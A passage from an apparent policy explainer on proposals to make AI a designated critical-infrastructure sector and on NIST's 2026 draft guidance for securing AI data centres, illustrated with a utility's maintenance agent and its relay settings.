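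A designation would not require a developer to get a licence for its model or warn the utility about an update. Under the proposal, Congress would separately empower the executive branch to set security baselines for AI infrastructure, and have CISA audit data centres and develop enforceable standards. Those standards would mainly protect AI companies from attack. They could reduce the risk that someone tampers with the maintenance agent's model, but they would not stop the developer from releasing a model that misreads blank fields.

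In 2024, the government refused to create sectors for space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that AI, unlike space, lacks adequate regulation and faces threats of its own, such as the theft of models. This answers only part of the objection, since AI is spread across other sectors at least as widely as space is, and the group stresses AI's wide spread in its own report.

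Former officials told CyberScoop they had practical doubts. Matt Hayden, once an assistant homeland security secretary, predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should lead, with the Commerce and Treasury departments already prominent in AI policy. He also cited ANCHOR-CI, a programme that began in July 2026 and lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. That could cover the largest developers sooner than a new sector would. Bob Kolasky, who led CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually, but he warned that some of the existing 16 sectors work much better than others.

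### NIST's draft on AI data-centre security

The supplier's servers need protection however the government classifies the sector. In July 2026, NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) as an initial public draft and took comments until 25 September. The draft is voluntary for private companies and lays the groundwork for later guidelines. It covers the computers that train and run models, but leaves physical security, power and cooling equipment, supply chains and personnel to related work.

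Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. They recommend logging users' requests and the model's answers, checking every user and device continuously, and using hardware that can detect altered start-up software. A person should also approve a model before it goes live. This could stop a supplier from accidentally installing the wrong version, but it would not help if the approver had never tested the model on relay settings.

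The draft also covers silent data corruption, in which a defective chip gets a calculation wrong without warning. This can make a model's answer wrong even if the model has no flaw and nobody has attacked it. If the wrong answer changed a relay setting, the supplier might repeat the request on another chip, get the right answer and never find the cause. Possible defences include screening chips for defects and checking results in software.

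Shared data centres create what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their models, and the data-centre company must guard against malicious code from either. One remedy is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the data-centre company. This would protect the utility's network details but could limit what the data-centre company can record for investigators, so the contract should specify who keeps the logs.

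The law firm Wiley, in an analysis published on Mondaq, notes that the draft emphasises the duties of companies that run data centres more than those of users or model owners. Wiley also expects the finished document to be used in procurement rules and contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. The draft is not ready for that use because it offers general recommendations without specific requirements that an auditor could test.
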